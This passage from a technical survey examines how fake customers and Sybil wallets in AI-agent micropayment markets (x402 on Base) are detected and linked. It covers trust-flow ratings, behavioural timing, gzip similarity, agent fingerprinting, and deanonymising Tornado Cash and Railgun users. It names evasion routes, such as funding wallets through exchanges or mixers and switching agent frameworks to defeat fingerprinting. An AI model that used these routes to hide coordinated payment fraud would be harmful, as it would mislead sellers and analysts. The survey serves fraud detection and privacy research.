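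Under amplified flow, each extra wallet that pays both the dishonest provider and the new service adds another $10 of capacity to the buyer's connection. At the fee of 1.7 cents per transaction that Ramji and colleagues assume, each wallet's two payments cost 3.4 cents, so a hundred wallets would give the new service a rating of $1,000 for about $3.40. Amplified flow performed best in the tests, but this growth makes it the version that loses most when the assumption fails.

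An attacker could bring this about by selling something cheap and useful before promoting a fraudulent service. A regular customer would be much more useful to the attacker than a buyer who had spent a single cent there, since each extra wallet would add only one cent to the rating in the second case.

Anduin also needs some payment history. It cannot rate providers for a buyer who has never paid anyone, and it cannot rate a particular provider until another customer links that provider to the buyer. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers, in which case the assumption of honesty applies to whoever compiled the list.

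### Refusing payments when trust runs out

A high rating in Anduin does not limit how much a buyer can lose, because the buyer still decides how much to pay. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses flow to control the payments themselves. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A smart contract allows a payment only if enough unused trust leads from the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents.

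Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to an attacker. The attacker can create thousands of identities that trust one another with $1,000 each, but honest agents still extend only $20 of trust to the whole group. They can therefore have at most $20 at risk at any one time.

A payment works like this:

1. Software outside the blockchain finds one or more paths with enough unused trust to cover the payment.
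2. The contract checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves that amount of trust on every link, so that no other payment can use it.
3. If the buyer reports good service, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds direct trust from the buyer to the seller equal to the payment.
4. If the buyer reports bad service, the contract permanently removes the reserved trust from the paths. The buyer does not get the money back.
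5. If the buyer reports nothing before a deadline, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds none.

The limit depends on a set of starting accounts that the designers assume are honest. A new seller can get $5 of trust from one of these accounts by paying a non-refundable $5 fee. An attacker can therefore buy trust for many identities, but must pay for all of it.

Malicious buyers could try to destroy trust between honest agents by paying for services and falsely reporting bad results. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by restricting the length of paths. With a maximum of six links per path, the trust destroyed between honest agents cannot exceed five times what the attackers have paid to honest sellers.

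In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed at its original limit, as proved. Under two simpler policies, which counted positive reviews or added up the reported value of good transactions, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. The protection also blocked many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments in it. Even with generous limits on the number and length of paths, the contract could accept only 50. Of the other 50, 44 were impossible under any path limits because the network did not contain enough trust. In denser artificial networks, the contract accepted almost all payments, so the method might work better in a larger market.

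Authorising a simple payment cost between 4 and 21 cents at the Ethereum prices in the paper. The median x402 payment in Anduin's data was one cent, so AgentValve would suit larger purchases or a cheaper network.

It limits the amount at risk at any one moment, not losses over time. A seller can gain trust with each satisfied customer, then cheat up to the new limit. If buyers do not notice the fraud before the deadline, the contract releases the reserved trust, and the seller can use it to cheat them again.

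## Linking wallets by behaviour when no money connects them

An operator who funds each wallet through an exchange leaves no shared funder to trace, but the wallets may still act together. The three wallets behind the wave of self-payments on Base in November 2025 all got their first money from exchanges. Ling and colleagues found that all three made their last payment within the same two seconds, just after 04:04 UTC on 28 November.

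Unrelated owners would almost never stop at the same moment by chance, though they might if they all depended on a service that went down. A single program is the more likely explanation, because these three wallets made nearly all the self-payments in the census.

Few groups of wallets leave such a specific trace. An analyst usually has only general habits to go on, such as when a wallet pays, how long it stays active and what it does. Those habits can suggest that a wallet runs on a script, or that two wallets run on the same script. The further inference that the two wallets have one operator is the hardest to justify.

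### Daily rhythm and lifespan

Scripts can run around the clock, but people sleep, so a wallet that pays when a person wants something should be busier at some hours than at others. Ling and colleagues measured this for payers with at least 50 settlements by fitting a 24-hour wave to each payer's activity and dividing the wave's amplitude by the payer's average rate. This is equivalent to drawing each payment as an arrow of length 1 pointing to its time on a 24-hour clock face, averaging the arrows, and doubling the length of the result.

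This amplitude is 0 for a wallet that pays equally often at every hour and 2 for one that always pays at the same hour. A wallet that pays steadily for twelve hours a day and rests for the other twelve scores about 1.3. The payer's time zone doesn't affect the score. Ling and colleagues scored payers rather than services because a service with customers around the world receives payments at all hours, even if each customer sleeps.

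They compared payers of services in Coinbase's catalogue with payers in the internal and fictitious classes:

| | Advertised services | Internal | Fictitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median daily amplitude | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Active on one day only | 6.08% | 2.09% | 2.13% |
| Share of payers active for over a week that lasted over four weeks | 59% | 80% | 94% |
| Median time from first to last payment | 16 days | 48 days | 220 days |

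An amplitude of 0.79 would fit a wallet that pays about four times as often in the busy half of its day as in the quiet half. At 0.08, the difference is only about 13%. A randomly chosen advertised-service payer has a higher amplitude than a randomly chosen fictitious payer about 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance). The figure falls to 78% against internal payers, partly because 7.4% of them have amplitudes above 1.5. Ling and colleagues therefore accept that some internal payments may serve real human demand.

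The amplitude can be high for reasons other than sleep. An agent that makes 50 purchases in one hour and never pays again scores 2. Even 50 payments at random times produce an average score of about 0.25. Payers of advertised services were active for much shorter periods, so part of the gap may come from short bursts of work. An honest agent that checks prices day and night could also be mistaken for a fake customer, because its activity is just as flat.

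Payments driven by real demand tend to come at irregular intervals, whereas a script that serves no demand can pay at exactly equal intervals for months. Ling and colleagues treat this regularity as evidence but not proof, since an honest agent may also run on a fixed schedule.

Fictitious and internal payers were the least likely to appear once and vanish, although analysts often suspect wallets that do so of being bots. Across the whole network, 72.64% of payers were active on only one day, so an operator who discarded each wallet after a day would be hard to pick out by lifespan.

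### A model trained on human judgements

Ling and colleagues also used a model combining several habits to examine the 457,400 payers whose payments their money-tracing rules had left unattributed. Seven annotators read summaries of 500 payers' behaviour and labelled each payer as organic (independent demand), non-organic or ambiguous. The majority labels were 280 non-organic, 158 organic and 62 ambiguous. Agreement was moderate to good, at 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

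The model used nine numbers for each payer:

- the number of payments, their total value and their average size
- the number of different payees
- the number of active days and the time from first to last payment
- the day-to-day variation in payments and the number on the busiest day
- a count of transactions that the wallet had sent itself

Ling and colleagues trained three types of model on the 438 payers with a clear label, leaving out all funding information so that the models would not simply repeat the results of tracing money. In tests, each type found about 84% or 85% of the payers that the annotators had labelled non-organic.

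By majority vote, the three models flagged 87.82% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. Ling and colleagues keep this figure out of their main results and warn that the labels may be biased. The annotators judged payers from much the same information that the models used, so if they mistook honest automation for manufactured traffic, the models learned the same mistake. Agreement among the models is weak confirmation because all three learned from the same labels. Honest and manufactured traffic also share many habits, so behaviour alone can't prove which kind a payer produces.

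The figure is also hard to reconcile with the models' test results. A model that recognises about 84% of manufactured payers would flag only about 84% of a population made up entirely of them. The higher share suggests that the unattributed payers differ from the labelled sample in ways that affect the models. The published confidence interval, 87.73% to 87.92%, is narrow because the models scored so many payers, and it does not account for wrong labels.

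A flag would describe how one payer behaves, so even a correct one would not link that payer's wallet to any other. Ten thousand flagged payers could all share one operator or each have a different one.

### Comparing wallets by compression

To link wallets, an analyst has to compare them with one another. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, do this with gzip, an ordinary program for compressing files. They first turn each wallet's history into a string of symbols. For every transaction, the string records three things:

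- the time since the wallet's previous transaction, in one of 16 ranges that run from "same block" to "over 30 days"
- the structure of the computation, such as how many contract calls it involved and whether any failed
- the contract function that the wallet called, if it is among the 100 most common

Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy. If two wallets have followed the same routine, their strings compress much better together than separately. Writing C(x) for the compressed length of string x, and xy for the two strings joined end to end, the normalised compression distance is

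NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] ÷ max(C(x), C(y)).

It is close to 0 for nearly identical histories and close to 1 for unrelated ones.

In a simplified example, each letter stands for one transaction, and a compressor uses 1 byte for a new letter and 2 bytes for a repeat of any earlier passage, however long. (Gzip's real rules are more complicated.) Wallet x has the history PQRSTUVW, wallet y has PQRSTUVX, and wallet z has ABCDEFGH. Each history takes 8 bytes alone. Storing x and y together takes 11 bytes, with 8 for x, 2 for a reference to PQRSTUV and 1 for the final X.

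| Pair | Size apart | Size together | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 8 and 8 | 11 | (11 − 8) ÷ 8 = 0.375 |
| x and z | 8 and 8 | 16 | (16 − 8) ÷ 8 = 1 |

Bartnicki and Chudziak tested the method on wallets from an airdrop by Hop, a service for moving tokens between networks. Hop's published list labels wallets as ordinary users or Sybils. They added a third group, arbitrage bots, which trade on price differences between exchanges and are automated but not Sybils. They also removed transactions with contracts used almost exclusively by one group, since these would have revealed which group a wallet belonged to.

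In each of ten rounds they drew 300 wallets from each group, so one third of the wallets were Sybils. They then checked how many of each Sybil wallet's ten nearest neighbours were also Sybils. The table compares gzip with a simpler method that weighs how often each symbol occurs but ignores the order:

| What the string records | Sybil share of neighbours, gzip | Sybil share of neighbours, symbol counts |
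|---|---|---|
| Timing | 56.0% | 45.9% |
| Timing and function | 62.7% | 50.5% |
| Timing, function and structure | 75.4% | 60.6% |

The best result is well above the 33% that chance would give, and using the order of a wallet's actions clearly helped. Bartnicki and Chudziak also report a "top-10 recall" of 92.2%, which they describe as the share of Sybil wallets with at least one other Sybil among their ten nearest neighbours. If that is what it measures, 92.2% is below chance, because ten wallets drawn at random would include a Sybil about 98% of the time.

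A more serious limitation is that the labels show which wallets are Sybils but not who ran them. Two neighbours could belong to different people who automated the same steps to qualify for the airdrop, so the 75.4% measures how well the method finds wallets of the same kind, not wallets run by the same operator. The method also did poorly when Bartnicki and Chudziak used it to divide all the wallets into groups. It scored about 0.10 on scales where 1 is a perfect match with the labels. They present it as a way to find candidates near a wallet already under suspicion.

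They also tested whether wallets remain recognisable over time. When they compared the later half of each wallet's history with the earlier halves of other wallets' histories, 69.3% of a Sybil's neighbours were still Sybils, against 70.7% within the later period. But recall fell from 93.3% to 78.2%, so more Sybils had no Sybil neighbour at all, if recall is defined as they describe.

Another test disguised the Sybil wallets by shifting the times of some transactions, swapping others and inserting actions typical of ordinary users. With the heaviest disguise, gzip still recognised 98.1% of them. However, the comparison set may still have contained each wallet's original history. That would explain why gzip recognised 100% of the undisguised wallets when its nearest-neighbour accuracy in the ordinary test was only about 70%. If so, the test shows that gzip can recognise a disguised copy of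 a known wallet, not that it can find an unknown accomplice.

Much of the signal would disappear on x402. Most payments call the same function of the same token contract, so the function and structure symbols would hardly vary. That leaves timing, for which the Sybil share of neighbours was 56.0%. An analyst could add payees and amounts to the string, but independent customers who buy the same data from the same seller would also match on those.

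Computing time would be a problem for a full search but not for a targeted one. A laptop took about 90 seconds to compare all pairs among 900 wallets. At that speed, comparing all pairs of the 491,587 payers in the Base census would take about ten months, but comparing one suspicious wallet with all the others would take about two minutes.

### Why the airdrop detector scored higher

Liu and colleagues report much better results for their airdrop detector, which found 91.8% of the labelled Sybil addresses. Of the addresses it flagged, 94.3% carried the Sybil label. It uses 75 features: seven based on times, 60 on amounts and eight on the network of transfers. A model called LightGBM combines them by building many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

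The detector uses nearby transfers as well as behaviour. LightGBM, given simpler features of each address alone, found only 71.5% of the Sybils, and 78.2% of the addresses it flagged were Sybils. An operator who sends money through exchanges could hide some of the connections that improved the detector's score.

The labels may have helped too, because they rest on the judgement of Binance's analysts. If the analysts looked for addresses that acted at the same time, a model that uses timing would tend to agree with their labels. The airdrop was for customers who had passed Binance's identity check, but Liu and colleagues do not mention using identity records to establish who controlled each address.

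The most informative features included the dates on which an address first joined an airdrop activity, first made a transaction and first received money for fees. An x402 payer that uses a facilitator may never receive fee money or send a transaction of its own. Lifespan would also mislead the detector. Liu and colleagues excluded addresses active for more than a year, reasoning that Sybil operators usually abandon addresses quickly, but the fictitious payers on Base outlasted everyone else.

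### What sellers and facilitators can see

Sellers and facilitators have evidence that never reaches the blockchain. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes three text fields that accompany a payment request: the web address of the item, a description of it, and a reason, supplied by the buyer's software, that typically identifies the requester. Both the seller and the facilitator receive these fields before the payment settles. If fifty wallets with no common funder all send the same account name or session code, they very probably belong to one customer.

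Stantchev considers these fields a privacy risk because they can contain names, email addresses or bank details, and built a filter that replaces personal data before the request leaves the buyer's computer. On 2,000 synthetic requests, 97.2% of the filter's detections were correct, and it found roughly 83% of the personal data. An honest firm would have good reason to use such a filter, but the filter would also remove some of the clues that link wallets. The seller could still see which item each wallet requested.

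A seller sees only its own customers, while a large facilitator sees requests to many sellers. The largest facilitator on Base handled most of the settlements in the census, so it could compare wallets across much of the market using request data that outside researchers do not have.

A website can also record how its visitors behave. Three studies from 2026 used such records to identify AI agents:

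- Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, had six agent products visit a test site 30 times each. They recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of each connection and the agents' actions on the page. With all of these, a classifier identified every product correctly, and it also told them apart from 30 human volunteers.
- Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, ran seven products about 1,000 times each on tasks such as booking a flight. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements identified the products almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are right with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.)
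- Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the language model behind an agent. They ran 14 models in one framework, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. The average F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.79 on four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

Many of these clues are missing when an agent buys data by sending a request directly to a seller's server, because there is no page to scroll or click. The seller would have to rely on timing and connection details. In tests by Kang and colleagues, timing alone was 85.7% accurate, web request headers were 82.0% accurate, and details of the encrypted connection were 76.7% accurate. Timing worked only after many requests and did poorly throughout the first 30.

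Adding random delays gives an operator little lasting protection. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that delays sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained without them, but it recovered most of its accuracy after training on delayed traces. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did than on when they did it.

### The same software or the same operator

Suppose two firms that have never heard of each other install the same open-source agent, connect it to the same language model and leave its hourly schedule unchanged. Their agents pay at the same minutes past the hour, buy from the same kinds of seller and retry failed requests in the same way. A behavioural method would link the firms' wallets because the agents run the same software, even though the firms are independent.

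This objection is serious because many of the habits detected in the fingerprinting studies are built into the software. Wang and colleagues found that the agent product Skyvern enters most of a long text at once, then types the last 20 characters one at a time, about 10 milliseconds apart. They traced this habit to a rule in Skyvern's source code, so it should appear for anyone who uses that version. Kang and colleagues ran three of their six products on the same language model and could still tell them apart perfectly, which shows that much of an agent's behaviour comes from the software around the model.

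Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the effect of the framework by running six models in two frameworks and training classifiers to recognise the models. When training and testing used the same framework, F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.83. When the framework changed, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. A single operator could therefore make two groups of agents look unrelated by running them in different frameworks, even if both groups used the same model.

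Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat two agents as the same system if they had identical infrastructure and made decisions in the same way. But neither they nor the other fingerprinting teams compared separate operators who ran the same software. The wallet studies did not make this comparison either, because their labels, which came from Hop's list, Binance's analysts and the census annotators, identified each wallet's type and not its operator. So none of these studies measured how often similar behaviour links wallets that belong to different people.

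The strength of a behavioural match as evidence of a shared operator depends on how often wallets with different operators but the same software behave alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of same-operator pairs behave alike, compared with 1% of random pairs. A match is then 90 times as common among same-operator pairs, which looks like strong evidence. But if 60% of pairs with different operators and the same software also behave alike, a match is only 1.5 times as common among same-operator pairs as among those pairs. A popular framework with default settings could easily make unrelated wallets behave alike that often.

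Operators make some choices themselves, and these may leave traces. When Lugoloobi and colleagues instructed agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure, the F1 score of a classifier trained on the original instructions fell from 0.92 to 0.44 on one shopping task. Instructions clearly affect behaviour, so two firms using identical software might look different if their instructions differ. However, the study was testing a defence and did not try to tell operators apart by their instructions.

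Sudden changes may be more informative than steady habits. Shared software is a less convincing explanation for fifty wallets switching to a new seller in the same minute than for fifty wallets following the same hourly schedule. The analyst would still have to rule out a public cause, such as a software update or an outage. For example, on 25 October 2025, the launch of PING, a token that people could create by making x402 payments, raised daily settlements on Base by about 1.46 million. Wallets that became active that day may have had nothing in common except an interest in PING.

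Details of the computer could also help a seller tell whether two agents share a machine, although they were worse at identifying products. In the FP-Agent study, Wang and colleagues found that browser details such as screen size and fonts identified products with an F1 score of only about 0.80, partly because three products run on the same Mac produced the same fingerprint. Such a match helps a seller much less when agents run on their supplier's computers. One fingerprint accounted for 64% of the visits by ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, and other customers of the same service may well produce it too.

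## What mixers, shielded pools and one-time addresses hide

An operator who funds agent wallets through an exchange hides the wallets' common source from the public, but the exchange still knows which customer withdrew the money. Mixers, shielded pools and one-time addresses can hide links between wallets without any company keeping such a record. Researchers have re-linked some of these wallets by studying what users did before and after using these tools, such as withdrawing to an address they had already used. This did not require breaking the cryptography.

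### How each tool removes links from the graph

In the earlier example of five addresses, B and C both got their first $10 from A, which is the best evidence that they belong together. If A had used a mixer, the ledger would show a transfer from A to a pool and separate transfers from the pool to B and C, so the graph would have no edge from A to B or from A to C.

Tornado Cash, a widely used mixer on Ethereum, makes deposits interchangeable by fixing their size. Each of its pools takes only one amount, such as 1 ether or 100 USDC. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, describe how it works:

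1. The user's software generates a random secret and computes a commitment from it, which is a number that does not reveal the secret.
2. The user deposits exactly 1 ether together with the commitment, and the pool's contract adds the commitment to a public list.
3. Later, the user creates a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that she knows the secret behind one of the listed commitments, but not which one.
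4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to the address she names.

To stop anyone from withdrawing twice, the contract also requires a nullifier, a second number computed from the same secret. It rejects any nullifier that has appeared before, but only someone who knows the secret can match a nullifier to its commitment. A new address has no ether for the network fee, so a relayer can submit the withdrawal, much as a facilitator submits an agent's payment, and keep a small part of the money.

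A shielded pool also lets users pay one another inside it. Railgun, the main example on Ethereum, accepts deposits of any size in many tokens. Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026), in *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, explain that Railgun holds money as notes, each worth a certain sum. An outsider can see how many notes an internal payment used up and how many it created, but not the amounts, the payer or the payee.

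Suppose A deposits $100 and pays a stranger $60 inside the pool, and the stranger withdraws $35. The ledger shows $100 going in and $35 coming out. An analyst who managed to trace the $35 to A's deposit would know where the money came from, but would be wrong to conclude that A had received it.

One-time addresses hide that payments go to the same recipient, but leave the payments themselves public. *HFIPay* (2026) traces the idea from CryptoNote, the design underlying the cryptocurrency Monero, to an Ethereum standard called ERC-5564. The recipient publishes one long-lived key. For each payment, the sender combines it with a fresh random key to compute a new address, so ten payments to one seller go to ten addresses. Only the recipient can spend from these addresses.

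*A Private Smart Wallet with Probabilistic Compliance* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) notes that the flow of funds remains traceable. If the seller later moves the money from all ten addresses to one, that links them again. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol in which agents spend within limits set by a human owner and use a new address for every transaction. Wang acknowledges that moving the funds back to the owner's vault also relinks the addresses.

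| Tool | What the ledger still shows | What it no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-amount mixer | Every deposit and withdrawal | Which deposit paid for which withdrawal |
| Shielded pool | Every deposit and withdrawal, with token and amount | The same, plus who paid whom inside the pool |
| One-time addresses | Every transfer and its amount | That several addresses have one recipient |

### Counting the possible sources

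The anonymity set of a withdrawal is the group of deposits, or users, that could be its source given the evidence. Wu and colleagues give the example of a pool in which three people have each deposited 1 ether before a withdrawal. The set has three members, so a random guess is right one time in three. If one user's mistake lets an analyst link their deposit to a different withdrawal, two candidates remain and a guess is right half the time, so the other users lose some privacy.

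A simple count treats all candidates as equally likely, which they seldom are. Shannon entropy takes the differences into account. If candidate i has probability pᵢ of being the source, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and 2^H is the effective size of the set, meaning the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the analyst just as uncertain. Here are three cases with 1,000 candidates each:

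| Probabilities | Entropy | Effective size | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 equal | 9.97 bits | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One has 50%, the other 999 share the rest | 5.98 bits | 63 | 50% |
| Ten have 9% each, the other 990 share the rest | 4.45 bits | 22 | 9% |

In the second case, the leading candidate contributes 0.5 bits and the other 999 together contribute 5.48. The set still has 1,000 members, but the analyst is about as uncertain as she would be with 63 equally likely candidates.

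The effective size can also be misleading. It is smaller in the third case than in the second, yet an analyst who accuses the most likely candidate is right only 9% of the time, compared with 50% in the second. All these figures depend on assigning sensible probabilities to the candidates, and the studies of real pools differ mainly in where they get those probabilities.

### What researchers have linked on Tornado Cash

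An early large count comes from Tutela, the 2022 tool whose address-linking rules for Ethereum came up earlier. Using transactions up to October 2021, Wu and colleagues flagged about 42,800 of 97,300 Tornado Cash deposits as potentially compromised. Three rules found nearly all of them, with some overlap:

- For 18,600 deposits, the same address had also withdrawn from the same pool.
- For 18,900, the depositing address had at least three transactions outside the mixer with an address that withdrew.
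- For 16,200, an address's deposits matched another address's withdrawals across several pools. An example would be two deposits in the 1-ether pool and five in the 0.1-ether pool, followed by the same combination of withdrawals elsewhere.

All these links are inferences. Wu and colleagues tested their general address-linking methods against groups of addresses known from Ethereum's name service, but they report no such test for the mixer rules and expect false positives. For a time, Tornado Cash rewarded people for leaving money in its pools, so some of the users who reused an address may not have been trying to hide.

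Cristodaro and colleagues covered activity on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to August 2024. Reused addresses and direct transfers between depositors and withdrawers linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals, depending on the network. A third rule paired each remaining deposit with the earliest withdrawal in later blocks. This added 15 to 22 percentage points, for totals of 34.7% on Ethereum and Polygon and 21.1% on BNB Smart Chain.

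The timing rule produced most of the links but is the weakest of the rules. Ethereum's 1-ether pool paid out 58,222 withdrawals in less than five years, an average of more than 30 a day. If a user waits a day before withdrawing, dozens of other withdrawals will typically come first, and the rule will pair her deposit with one of them.

Cristodaro and colleagues call the timing rule speculative. They had no known answers to check any of the three rules against, but they compared transfers between depositors and withdrawers with transfers among randomly chosen addresses, and found more between depositors and withdrawers than chance would explain. This supports the rule about direct transfers but doesn't test the timing rule, although their abstract also describes the timing matches as very unlikely to arise by chance.

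### What researchers have linked on shielded pools

Railgun's freedom to deposit any amount gives an analyst a clue that Tornado Cash removes. Huseynov and colleagues applied four rules to 47,596 withdrawals of ether on Ethereum. The table shows how many links each rule added to those before it:

| Evidence for a link | Withdrawals added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The withdrawal went to an address that had deposited earlier | 2,904 | 6.10% |
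| The depositing and withdrawing addresses had paid each other directly | 3,099 | 12.61% |
| A depositing address paid the network fee for the withdrawal | 712 | 14.11% |
| Only one depositor's deposits add up to the amount withdrawn | 1,683 | 17.65% |

Huseynov and colleagues treat the first rule as free of false positives by definition and the others as inference. They had no independent record of who owned the addresses. Even the first rule may produce false positives, because a Railgun user can withdraw to any public address. Someone with a private balance may have paid a person who had once made a deposit. In 710 of the 2,904 cases, Railgun's screening tool had flagged the deposits, so the money could go back only to the address it came from.

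The fourth rule matches withdrawals to sums of earlier deposits. If one person deposited 3.10 and 4.25 ether and a withdrawal of 7.35 follows, the match may show that she made it. Usually several combinations of deposits fit, so Huseynov and colleagues counted how often each deposit appeared in them, treated the counts as probabilities and calculated the entropy. When they considered deposits from the previous 30 days, the median withdrawal lost 3.42 bits of entropy. That divides the effective size of the anonymity set by about 10.7, so a set equivalent to 1,000 deposits would shrink to about 93.

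This loss is an estimate of what an analyst might believe, not whether she would be right. A deposit can fit many sums without being the source, and the 30-day window can exclude the real source. Among users who reused an address, one in ten waited more than 114 days, and Huseynov and colleagues estimate that money stays in the pool for about 183 days on average.

Guo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Anonymity Gap*, avoid guesses about behaviour. They start with every address that deposited before a given withdrawal and remove those that the protocol's own public rules make impossible:

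- Railgun stores notes in successive lists of 65,536 entries, and a withdrawal reveals which list its notes are on.
- It also reveals how recent a version of that list it relies on, which excludes later notes.
- Notes in one token cannot pay for a withdrawal in another.
- The amounts going in and out must balance.

Guo and colleagues then trace the remaining notes back through any hidden transfers to find every address from which the money could have entered the pool. They did this for 186,356 withdrawal transactions from Railgun and Hinkal, another shielded pool. The set of possible addresses shrank by an average of 40.1% to 59.0%, depending on the protocol and network.

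This is a small loss of entropy, because halving a set of equally likely candidates removes only one bit. Of the Railgun withdrawals, 69.8% still had more than 1,000 possible sources. But 1,228 withdrawals across both protocols (0.7%) had only one possible source. In one of these, a user withdrew AAVE, a token that few others had deposited. Of the 63,213 notes in the pool, only 46 could have held AAVE, and all 46 traced back to a single address out of 8,766.

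If Guo and colleagues modelled the protocols correctly, this method needs no known answers, because it uses public rules to rule out addresses. But when only one address remains, that shows only where the money entered the pool. Its owner could have paid someone else inside the pool, so the result does not establish that one person controls both the address where the money entered and the one where it left.

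### Thieves, and models trained to find them

The rates above describe all users, including many who took little care. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines people with a strong reason to hide. It collects 27 publicly investigated attacks from 2020 to 2025 whose proceeds went through Tornado Cash or Railgun, with 9,300 deposits and withdrawals. Of the three representative linking rules tested, the broadest covered only 4 of the 27 cases.

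Fu and colleagues then tried to identify transactions from the same case without matching deposits to withdrawals. Their system, MixGuard, combines address features, the routes money took before and after the mixer, and the pattern of nearby transfers. It forms small groups of closely related transactions, then merges groups that have weaker ties.

In tests on cases that were not in its training data, 95.76% of the transactions MixGuard flagged were part of a laundering case. The groups it formed were 98.40% pure, meaning they seldom mixed transactions from different cases. A case could be spread over several groups, and the top ten groups contained 95.95% of its transactions on average. Fu and colleagues also ran the system on data from January 2026 and identified four incidents involving more than $15 million.

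Fu and colleagues took their known answers from the conclusions of public investigators, which they checked against the ledger. This is better than testing one rule against another, but the investigators also had to infer some links from transactions, so the scores may be partly circular, like those of the airdrop detector.

Public reports can also be incomplete. In *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2026) used evidence from the path into Tornado Cash to suggest withdrawals by the same thieves. They found reports that corroborated 222 of 442 candidates for the theft from the exchange KuCoin and 47 of 82 for the theft from the exchange Liquid. Nobody knows how many of the rest are errors and how many are correct links that no investigator has published.

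Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Your Account*, trained a graph neural network to predict whether two accounts that had used Tornado Cash belonged to the same owner. It reached an AUC of 97.07% on 16,805 labelled links. They had guessed these labels from the last digits of the fees that users set and from the times of deposits and withdrawals. The model also receives the times, so it could score well partly by relearning the labelling rule.

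They also tested it on 140 links based on Ethereum's name service, where one account had passed a name to another or created a subname for it. The AUC fell to 84.26% on these links, and 71.77% of the links it predicted matched the labels. These labels aren't certain either, since people can give or sell names to others.

Even on the larger set, the reported false positive rate was 17.33%. If that rate held in a real search, comparing one account with 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about 173 false links.

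### What a pool would hide about a fleet of agents

A fixed-amount mixer would mainly hide how an agent fleet was funded. The median x402 payment is about a cent, far below the 100 USDC that a Tornado Cash pool might require, so an operator would mix the money that funds a wallet, not each purchase. The purchases would stay public. In the census by Ling and colleagues, the 337 wallets that paid one hub would still form a star if their money had come from a pool. But an analyst could no longer see that the wallets shared a funder, and if the hub's receipts also went into a pool, she couldn't show that the money returned to the same party. The payments would probably count as unattributed.

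The pool wouldn't hide the wallets' behaviour or the details in their payment requests. Stantchev points out that neither the seller nor the facilitator advertises how long it keeps those details.

Using a pool repeatedly also gives an analyst more to work with. Suppose 1,000 depositors could have funded an agent's wallet, and the time and amount of the withdrawal fit only a fifth of them. That leaves 200 candidates. If the analyst knows that the same operator funded three more wallets, and each withdrawal independently fits a fifth of the depositors, she can keep only the depositors who fit all four:

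1,000 × (1/5)⁴ = 1.6

On average, about 1.6 depositors besides the real source would fit all four by chance. With eight wallets, a chance match would be very unlikely.

This calculation applies only if the analyst already knows that the withdrawals belong together. If she has wrongly grouped four wallets with different owners, there is still about an 80% chance that at least one depositor will fit all four clues. She would then have a suspect but no sign from the calculation that the group was wrong. In a search for hidden common ownership, she is usually trying to find out whether the wallets belong together in the first place.

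She could group them by other evidence, such as behaviour or a shared hub. MixGuard's results suggest that grouping can work well when thieves move large sums in bursts. Fu and colleagues did not test grouping on agents' small, steady payments, which may look much more like other users' payments.

The clues must also be independent. If an operator funds fifty wallets within an hour, the wallets' withdrawal times count as one clue, and multiplying by 1/5 fifty times would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

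How much a pool hides also depends on its size. On Base, where many agent payments take place, Guo and colleagues found that Hinkal withdrawals had 499 possible source addresses on average, and 138 of the 5,851 withdrawals had only one. The number of users could be much lower than the number of addresses. If one operator had deposited from 300 of 499 addresses, the set would contain at most 200 separate parties. Because addresses are easy to create, an operator can use them to pose as many customers and also to make a pool look more crowded than it is.

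If an operator's deposits and withdrawals share no address, distinctive amount or timing pattern, the linking rules in these studies find no match. In a fixed-amount pool, every earlier deposit may then be about equally likely to be the source of a given withdrawal. A better model would not help, because the ledger does not contain the missing information. The absence of a link would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the wallets were independent.

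### Why honest agents need privacy

Funding a wallet from a pool is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because honest firms have good reasons to hide their payments. *A402* (2026), which proposes an alternative to x402, lists the public recording of every interaction as a threat to business privacy. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an agent's activity on a blockchain can reveal its owner's intentions, investments and trading strategy. Wu and colleagues argue that a business would not pay its suppliers on a blockchain if competitors could see who the suppliers were and how much they received.

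Suppose a shipping company is considering a new route and its agents start buying port and weather data for one region. Each payment shows the seller's address, which a public catalogue may link to a service. A rival that had identified the company's wallets could learn of the plan months before any announcement.

Some designs try to keep such payments private while letting the payer prove selected facts about them. Rizzini and colleagues describe several:

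- **Viewing keys** let a chosen auditor decrypt private transactions. The disclosure is crude, because whoever gets the key for a transaction sees all of its details.
- **Proofs of innocence** show that money did not come from a listed set of deposits, such as those of known thieves, without revealing which deposit it did come from. Railgun uses a version of this.
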